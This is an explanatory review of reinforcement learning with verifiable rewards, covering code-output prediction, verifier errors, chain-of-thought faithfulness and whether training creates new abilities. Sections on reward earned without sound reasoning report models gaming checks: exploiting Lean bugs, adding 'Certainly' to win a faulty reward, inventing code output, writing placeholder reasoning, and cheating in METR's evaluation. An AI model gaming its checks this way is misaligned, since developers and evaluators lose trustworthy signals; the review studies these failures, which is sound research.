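Meta trained Code World Model on execution traces, which record what happened when Python ran a program. Each trace lists the lines in the order they ran, with the values of the variables before each one and an ellipsis for any value that hasn't changed. Meta collected traces of more than 120 million functions. The model learned to predict every token in these traces, so it got feedback on every line of the execution. Meta later used reinforcement learning to train the model on software engineering, programming contests and mathematics, but not on predicting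 outputs.

*CWM* reports a smaller experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, in which adding traces to the training data raised the score on CRUXEval's output half from 44.6% to 73.9%, but on the input half only from 45.8% to 51.5%. The models were tested before any reinforcement learning, so imitation alone can teach a model much of the skill of predicting outputs.

The two approaches also work together. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, used a language model to rewrite traces as step-by-step explanations and discarded those that reached the wrong output. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the explanations, then used reinforcement learning on about 143,000 examples from programming contests, with a reward of +1 for the right output and −1 for a wrong one. On one set of contest programs, training on the explanations first still helped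 after reinforcement learning, especially for the smaller model. The 3-billion-parameter model predicted 59.4% of outputs correctly, compared with 45.9% for a copy trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the explanations. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 77.3% and 71.8%.

Other recent methods give feedback on the steps during reinforcement learning. *StepCodeReasoner* inserts markers into the program to expose its intermediate values, and reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat GPT-4o on CRUXEval. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, reward consistency between the steps of the model's reasoning, and report an average gain of 5.33 points on mathematics without further training. Step feedback is more reliable for code than for ordinary mathematics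 because an interpreter can supply the true value of every variable after every line.

### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used output prediction to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text. One removes adjacent repeated letters, and another adds a reversed copy of the string to the end. Applied in that order, the two turn "book" into "bok" and then "bokkob". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from their names what they did.

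Training had two stages. In the first, Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of one function at a time and had it predict the function's output for a short string. They kept the correct attempts, removed the code from the questions and trained the model to imitate the resulting examples, about 116,000 in all. Because the model never saw the code again, it had to learn what each function name meant.

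In the second stage, they split the functions into two sets, trained copies of the model on one set and tested them on the other. Each copy trained either on single functions or on pairs in which one function takes the other's output. It made 16 attempts per problem, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 for the right final string and 0 for anything else.

Training on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. It got about 90% of single functions right, but fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no chains of three or more. After training on pairs, it got 64% of the test pairs right, although it had never been trained to combine those functions. Accuracy also rose on chains longer than any in its training, from 5% to around 30% on chains of three and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four, with smaller gains on chains of five.

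If a model got each function right 90% of the time and combined them perfectly, it would get 73% of chains of three right. The trained model scored well below that, but its mistakes had changed. Before the second stage, more than half of the responses to chains of three ignored part of the chain, and more than a third misread how the functions were combined. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no response ignored part of the chain, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

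Imitation did much worse than reinforcement learning in the second stage. Yuan and colleagues gave another copy of the model the same pairs, collected its correct attempts, trained it to imitate them and repeated the process several times. This copy got only 15% of test pairs right and never more than 2.6% of chains of three. The comparison doesn't show which feature of reinforcement learning made the difference, because reinforcement learning also made failed attempts less likely, instead of learning only from successes, and used new attempts at every step instead of collecting them once per round.

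Giving the first-stage model more attempts didn't make up for the missing skill either. On chains of five functions, the model trained by reinforcement learning on both single functions and pairs led it by about 4 points when each had one attempt, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues first taught some copies of the model the basics of Countdown by imitation. Those copies solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions, with no Countdown practice, raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. On puzzles with four numbers, the copy that had practised on pairs reached about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. A copy that practised on pairs without first learning the basics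 of Countdown failed completely.

Outcome rewards can teach a model to combine skills if it already has the individual skills and its training problems require combining them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial, and real programming skills are harder to separate. The wider argument over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities also depends on evidence from other tasks.

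### Outputs that a model can guess

Many programs return one of only a few values. If a function returns True or False, a model can be right half the time without reading the code, and comparing its answer with the interpreter's output doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a careful trace.

Guessing weakens the training signal, though it doesn't necessarily stop the model from learning. Suppose a model traces the program in half of its attempts and guesses in the other half, and tracing gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the output is a long list that the model can't guess, then in a large GRPO group the traced attempts have an average advantage of about +0.90 and the guesses about −0.90. If the output is True or False, guesses are right half the time, and the averages shrink to about +0.44 and −0.44. If the program is also so long that tracing works only 55% of the time, the averages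 are about +0.05 and −0.05, so training barely favors tracing.

A system that writes its own problems can also reward problems that the model can only guess at. Suppose the model writes a program that checks whether the 50th digit of 3²⁰⁰ is even. It can't realistically do that calculation, so it guesses and is right half the time. Practising on this problem teaches the model nothing useful, but with eight attempts, Absolute Zero's formula gives the model that wrote it a reward of about 0.5 on average, not far below the maximum of 0.65.

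Qin and colleagues warn that rewarding only final outputs often leads to sparse rewards or to reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted. Developers can make guessing much harder with simple changes, such as favouring programs with long outputs, asking for intermediate values as well, or giving the model several inputs and rewarding it only if every answer is right. With five independent True-or-False answers, random guessing succeeds on average once in 32 attempts.

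### Long executions

A five-line program can run for millions of steps. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, so nearly every group of attempts would contain only failures. This problem is easier to fix for code than for theorems, because a developer can often make an easier version of the same problem by shortening the loop.

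Rahmani tested Code World Model on long executions, using programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most failures began when the model wrote down the wrong next line of the program, after which every later value was wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct next line each time, the model still had the right values after 128 steps in 90% of cases. That is about 99.9% accuracy per step, at which the model would have only a 44% chance of having the right values after 1,000 steps.

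Programs that process text lead to prediction errors even when they are short. Rahmani tested the model on chains of the string functions that Yuan and colleagues wrote, this time with the code visible. The test used only functions that the model handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If mistakes were independent, the model would get about 79% of five-function chains right, but it got 25%. It got all 70 five-function chains right when the functions worked with numbers, lists and other kinds of data.

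Rahmani's explanation is that the model reads tokens rather than letters. The separator "-." is one token on its own, but that token doesn't appear in the tokenized form of "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find the separator. This is plausible, though some of the functions also lengthen the string, which would make each later step harder.

Long executions also produce long chains of thought. Code World Model reached an 8,000-token limit on 4.1% of the programs in HumanEval, another set of short functions. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) had models update a single set of current values instead of adding every step to a growing history. They found that this helped on long executions of up to 14,000 steps.

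A model can sometimes predict a program's output without tracing each step. If a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000, a model that recognizes the sum can write 500,500 at once. The explanations that Maimon and colleagues used for training can summarize a long loop like this, unlike a line-by-line trace. But many programs have no such shortcut, and large multiplications and logarithms remain hard for models to do in text.

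High scores on CRUXEval are therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles large programs. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that the benchmark's simple functions make models look better at reasoning about code than they are. Inputs and outputs in real software are often complicated objects, so the researchers had to show models the structure of each one and ask only for the values.

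### Where tree search could help

Demski suggested tree search for formal proofs but not for predicting what code outputs. This makes sense because a prover has to choose among many possible steps at each point in a proof. When a program runs, the current line and the values of the variables determine the next step, so there is no strategy to find through search. A tree of different next steps would contain one correct branch and many mistakes. Making several attempts and taking the most common answer can still catch occasional slips.

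Working backwards from an output to an input is a different task from predicting the output. To find an input that makes a program return 1, a model may have to try several and see what each produces. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) likewise describes finding a program that fits given examples as a search, and predicting an output as keeping track of an execution.

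Absolute Zero Reasoner's behaviour fits this distinction. Its reasoning grew longer on all three tasks during training, but by far the most when it had to find an input. In one example, it tried several lists of numbers, working out the result of each, until one gave the required output. Problems that require finding an input or a program are thus closer to theorem proving, and adding them produced more than half of the system's gain in mathematics.

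### When the model can simply run the code

Coding agents can usually run a program and read the output, which is faster and more reliable than working it out in text. But Maimon and colleagues point out that an agent may need to install other software first, that unfinished code may not run at all, and that some machine-learning tasks take up to nine hours per run.

They tested whether a model writing code for programming contests could use predicted outputs in place of real ones. The model wrote a solution, predicted the code's output on the example tests in the question, compared the predictions with the expected outputs, and then submitted or revised the solution. The table shows the percentage of problems that two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model solved with one final submission. One version was trained further on contest problems alone, while the other also learned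 to predict outputs and fix its code.

| Feedback on the model's code | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Predicted outputs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Real outputs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Predicted outputs gave about half the improvement that real outputs did. On CodeContests, the model turned a failing solution into a passing one in 10.4% of cases and broke a passing one in 5.0%. Models without this training did worse when they followed the same procedure, and Qwen3-32B's score on CodeContests fell by 10.6 points. Maimon and colleagues observed that models struggled to predict the outputs and ignored the feedback.

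The improvement came from checking the code rather than from writing better first drafts. The model trained to predict outputs got 57.8% of CodeContests problems right in its first draft, slightly fewer than the 60.8% for the model trained only to solve contest problems. The comparison is imperfect because a model may write weaker first drafts when it has a chance to revise them.

Evidence is mixed on whether training models to predict code outputs makes them better programmers. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's coding score by 2.6 points in the Absolute Zero experiments, and *StepCodeReasoner* reports significant improvements on LiveCodeBench. But Rahmani cites research in which training on traces gave mixed or limited benefits, and one study in which it made models worse.

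Meta's experiment with 8-billion-parameter models is the clearest test on realistic software. The traces that raised the CRUXEval output score by 29 points barely changed the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them). Adding records of agents editing files, running commands and fixing bugs raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 22.1%.

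## Reward earned without sound reasoning

Interpreters, proof checkers and game engines all leave part of the model's work unchecked, so a model can reason badly and still earn the reward on any of Demski's three tasks. This is much harder on some tasks than on others.

### What each verifier checks

| Task | What the verifier establishes | What can still earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The proof establishes the statement as written in Lean | A proof of a mistranslated theorem |
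| Game | The moves were legal and the model won | Luck, or an opponent's mistakes |
| Code output | The predicted output matches the real one | A guess, or two mistakes that cancel out |

None of these programs checks the chain of thought. A Lean proof must still be a valid argument, even if the text before it is nonsense, whereas a list of moves or a predicted output contains no argument to check.

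Lean's guarantee also has limits. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems, including miniF2F and ProofNet. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults across the various versions and confirmed 398 of them. Some statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. A bug in Lean, since fixed, also let at least three unproved results from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 count as solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

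### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether models rely on the reasoning they write.

The first is causal importance. The researchers cut off the chain of thought after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its original answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average the difference over every cut-off point:

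CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything and that probability never changes, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the text and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms).

The other measure is sufficiency. The researchers delete the final answer from the chain of thought and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain of thought can pass with some steps missing. Neither measure shows whether the reasoning is correct.

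Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards, separately on each of 40 tasks from *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of puzzles with automatic checkers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it started reasoning. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle came to write only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

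This is probably because the model didn't need to reason in text to do these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the ones that reasoned, or slightly better. On the other tasks, the reasoning copies were about 18 points ahead. Similarly, removing the chain of thought from the Sokoban model in *RAGEN* barely changed its success rate.

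Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest MATH problems, from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42 respectively, as accuracy went from 11% to 56%. So outcome rewards can encourage useful reasoning when a problem requires it. A long proof or program probably requires it, at least for a small model, but a short function may not.

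A small amount of imitation training beforehand made a big difference. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and trained the model to imitate o3-mini's reasoning, without the final answers. They then applied the usual outcome reward. These are approximate results at the end of training.

| Examples imitated | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
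| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50 to 63% with larger numbers of them.

Adding either measure to the outcome reward also worked, without any written examples. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its chain of thought, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed any paraphrase of the question before scoring. The added rewards contain no information about how to solve the task, and they didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks where it started near zero.

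### Verifier errors when successes are rare

Even a checker that looks only at the answer can misjudge it. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong attempts it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right attempts it rejects.

Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a hard problem, and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and earn the reward. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 99 also earn it, so about half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The same verifier does very little harm on easy problems, where few attempts are wrong.

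| True success rate | Right attempts rewarded, per 10,000 | Wrong attempts rewarded, per 10,000 | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

False rejections matter less here. If the verifier also rejected 10% of right attempts, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong would rise only from 50% to 52% in the third row.

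The model can still learn when half of its rewarded attempts are wrong, because a right attempt is 100 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this advantage when the verifier's errors are random. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where J is the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At a success rate of 1%, this gap is about 10 with a perfect verifier and 7.1 with a false acceptance rate of 1%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the same false acceptance rate reduces the gap from about 32 to 9.5.

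In this theory, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up, as long as J is above zero. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. But real training time is limited, so slower learning can still lower the final score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that these models scored 20.8 without errors and, with J at 0.3, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that false acceptances did more harm in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At a rate of 10%, they lowered its average score by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for false rejections.

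### How much noise training can tolerate

Training often works surprisingly well despite random errors in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing 20% of groups lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2, though the uncertainty was wide enough that the true losses could be larger.

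Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update is still in the right direction, at 60% of its original size. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, though the lower figure is based on only two training runs.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that this kind of training is robust, and argues that some earlier experiments with supposedly wrong answers had accidentally included correct ones. Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflict by separating the types of error. Random reversals largely average out, but the *Noisy Data* paper used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, so training rewarded the same mistakes every time. This lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points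 when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show how badly a verifier's repeatable errors can harm training. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added deliberate faults to a correct verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every attempt earned the reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct work and stopped improving at about 64% accuracy.

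Rewarding the word "python" was far worse. The model began writing Python code and making up its output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with the correct verifier. The model associated the otherwise harmless word with this bad way of doing sums. Whether training collapses therefore depends on how often the model already behaves in the rewarded way and whether that behaviour tends to produce right answers.

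The verifier's initial error rate doesn't predict the final result of training. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted close answers and made it stricter, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final result was worse, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. By contrast, a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

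Real verifiers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker on one mathematics test rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. But exact rules don't help if they check the wrong thing. In one set of logic puzzles, the model was supposed to find a general rule, but the checker looked only at the model's labels for the examples. One model listed the labels without giving a general rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Absolute Zero avoids this problem by hiding half of the examples from the model.

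Exploiting a checker can also distort tests of finished models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

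### Gains from random rewards

With purely random rewards, J is zero, so a model should learn nothing. Yet Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on newer problems from the 2025 AIME.

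One explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into Qwen's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. The paper also found that the standard chat format sharply lowered Qwen's starting score, so much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could already do without that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers.

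Other researchers think the training rule contributes. GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move, and this limit may strengthen habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in code. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds this effect too small to explain the gains and reports improvements in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes what the starting model can already do. Even after replacing the mathematics questions with random tokens, it found that the result depended sharply on whether the prompt included instructions for solving a mathematics problem.

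The cause remains unsettled, but an improvement in a Qwen model on an old mathematics test is weak evidence that the reward taught it mathematics. This affects much of the research, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. It also makes controls more useful. For example, Liu and colleagues' training against random moves failed, which suggests that their gains from self-play would not have come from just any training.

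A reward can also accurately measure something irrelevant. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school word problems. Randomly reversing 10% of rewards did no measurable harm. Rewarding only correct format produced just 16% and 30% of the normal accuracy gain in two runs, even though the model learned to use the right format 97% of the time.

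### The best-protected task

Of the three tasks, formal proof is the least likely to reward an invalid argument. Lean checks every step of the submitted proof, so apart from software bugs, its false acceptance rate for the statement as written is essentially zero. A low rate matters most for proofs because successes on hard theorems are so rare that even a 1% false acceptance rate could make most rewarded proofs wrong. But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem was translated correctly or whether the text before the proof shows how the model found it.

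Checking code-output predictions with an interpreter works well for rejecting wrong outputs, but it does little to stop a model from earning reward by guessing when there are few possible answers. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats a model's choice after faulty reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and a systematic preference for some answers. Random guesses mostly add noise, but a preference is more harmful because it can be rewarded consistently. For example, if most programs in the training set return True, a model can earn a steady reward by always answering True.

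A game engine prevents illegal moves and false claims of victory, but it doesn't check whether the model played well. The random error from lucky poker hands averages out over many games, but a trick that beats one particular opponent works every time. Training therefore reinforces the trick, as in Liu and colleagues' runs against a fixed opponent.

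## New ability, old ability and transfer to other tasks

RLVR raises scores on the kinds of problem it trains on, often by a lot. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can do things its base model couldn't, or only does reliably what the base model did occasionally. The answer affects how far the training can go, because a method that only strengthens existing skills will eventually have none left to strengthen. Whether the improvement carries over to tasks outside the training is a separate question, and McLaughlin and Branwen made forecasts about it.

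### Better at one attempt, worse at 256

Researchers usually study the first question using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. For a single problem with success rate p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and as k grows, pass@k gets closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all. A problem with p = 0.01 adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

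Training can raise one of the two measures while lowering the other. Suppose half the problems in a test are easier and half are harder, and training changes the success rates as follows.

| | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on easier problems | 40 | 80 |
| Success rate on harder problems | 1 | 0.1 |
| pass@1 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| pass@16 | 57.4 | 50.8 |
| pass@256 | 96.2 | 61.3 |

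Training nearly doubles accuracy, but the base model solves more of the test than the trained model once each gets six attempts. The fall on the harder problems is plausible because, as Plyusov and colleagues showed, an update that makes a common method more likely makes unusual ones less likely.

The best measure depends on whether the answers can be checked. A user proving theorems in Lean can discard 255 failed proofs and keep the one that works. Pass@1 matters far more when there is no verifier, because the user has to trust a single answer.

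### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison on a large scale. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem on tests ranging from school word problems to the AIME. They also compared pairs of models on programming and on mathematics with diagrams.

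The trained models led at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Yue and colleagues also found that, during training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

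The base model also solved nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems with a success rate near 100% and the number with a success rate of zero. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce and adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

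The choice of training algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and with all six the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher when k was large. Because the trained models' answers were less varied, the researchers also tried sampling from them more randomly, which helped a little but didn't close the gap with the base model.

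Distillation, in which a small model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation, unlike RLVR, can add new reasoning patterns. The smaller model did learn something from R1, but R1 developed much of its reasoning through outcome rewards, so the comparison doesn't establish whether R1's own base model already had those patterns.

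Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and leave open whether much more training would take a model past its base.

### Counting only sound reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. A model that can rule out implausible answers will do better. Some of the base models' success at large k could therefore be luck.

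Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions themselves, looking at AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. After excluding one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound chain of thought for five out of six problems. This result is reassuring, but six problems are too few to settle much.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this check systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of thought several times.

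By ordinary pass@k, they saw the same crossing as Yue and colleagues. When they required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorized its answers. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC competition, because the base model could solve those problems with sound reasoning if given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, whose physics problems and free-form answers differ from anything in its training.

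This evidence depends on a fairly small judge model. If it tends to reject sound but untidy solutions, it will underrate the base model, whose writing is less polished. Wen and colleagues read cases where the base model occasionally reached the right answer but the judge rejected all its reasoning, and they agreed with the judge. The mathematics result still comes from one pair of models.

In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, so ordinary pass@k is more trustworthy. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, trained with RLVR, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. On the same benchmark, Yue and colleagues had found the usual pattern with DeepCoder-14B, where the starting model overtakes the trained one at large k. Both trained models started from distilled versions of R1, which suggests that the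 outcome depends on the details of the training and that neither result holds for RLVR in general.

### Longer training on more varied problems

ProRL, an Nvidia project, offered a different explanation for the crossing curves. According to Wen and colleagues, it argued that earlier models may have trained on a single subject and stopped before they began to explore. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks.

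*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its base on a range of puzzles. In graph colouring, the model must colour points so that no two connected points share a colour. Boxnet is a planning puzzle about moving boxes. In the last two columns, both models get the same number of attempts.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt (%) | ProRL, 1 attempt (%) | Attempts | Base (%) | ProRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
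| Graph colouring | 14.0 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12.0 | 96.0 | 1,024 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0.0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Boxnet | 2.4 | 9.7 | 8,192 | 33.2 | 47.5 |

On the first two puzzles, the base model almost completely catches up with the trained model, so training improved reliability without extending what the model could solve. On Boxnet, a gap of 14 points remains after 8,192 attempts, which is much better evidence of a new ability. *The Invisible Leash* also lists tasks on which coverage shrank, as it did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Longer and more varied training therefore seems to extend a model's abilities on some tasks and narrow them on others.

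The 20-point version of graph colouring shows how hard it is to say what counts as a new ability. The base model's accuracy on one attempt rounds to zero, yet it solves 90.1% of the problems within 4,096 attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 1 in 1,800 per attempt. Training raised accuracy on one attempt to 88%. In one sense the base model could already do the task, but it succeeded too rarely for nearly any practical purpose.

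Pass@k alone can't settle whether an ability is new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an extremely large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so any ability is "old" at some k. They reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That reply is fair for AIME problems but much weaker for a success rate of 1 in 1,800.

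### Tasks on which the base model never succeeds

A cleaner test would start from a task that the base model always fails. It is hard to show that a model always fails, because even 1,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. GRPO also provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so progress has to start with easier problems, partial credit or a lucky success.

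Huang and colleagues' smaller model made progress on 5-digit multiplication only when its training included easier problems with shorter numbers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models learned extremely difficult problems from an initial pass@k of zero, provided the reward gave sufficiently fine-grained partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports grokking, or sudden generalization after long training, in models trained on families of generated programming problems. Earlier examples mostly came from small supervised tasks. Grokking would fit Branwen's remark that narrow systems can suddenly generalize, but in this paper it occurred only with suitable training.

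However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon* argues that models fail to learn some problems even when they earn rewards on them, so better ways of assigning reward won't fix every failure.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives one possible reason. Suppose a problem takes two steps, and a wrong first step still leads to the right answer 20% of the time by luck. If the model completes the second step only 10% of the time after a right first step, wrong first steps earn more reward on average, and training makes them more common. If it completes the second step 40% of the time, right first steps earn more, and training makes those more common, as intended. The paper proves for a simplified model that RLVR can succeed or get stuck depending on how likely the base model is to choose correctly at the start. It suggests that this may be why results vary so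 much between base models.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes a model better at small sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model can then complete long chains of reasoning that were absent before. This could reconcile much of the evidence. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will get all five right once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 50%, the model will solve the whole problem about 3% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would not have put them together in any realistic number of attempts. The clearest experimental case is Yuan and colleagues' work with string functions, in which training on pairs taught the model to combine functions it had only known separately.

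So RLVR probably can give models new abilities, at least by combining things they could already do in new ways. Most published training runs on standard mathematics problems seem to achieve less. None of these experiments shows a model learning a skill when it started with none of the parts, and Hwang and colleagues' chess experiment suggests that a modest amount of training isn't enough for that.

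### From mathematics to code, law and medicine

The broadest study of transfer is *Breaking Barriers*, by Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025). They tested 18 open models, mostly with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each against the model it started from. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medical, legal and financial questions.

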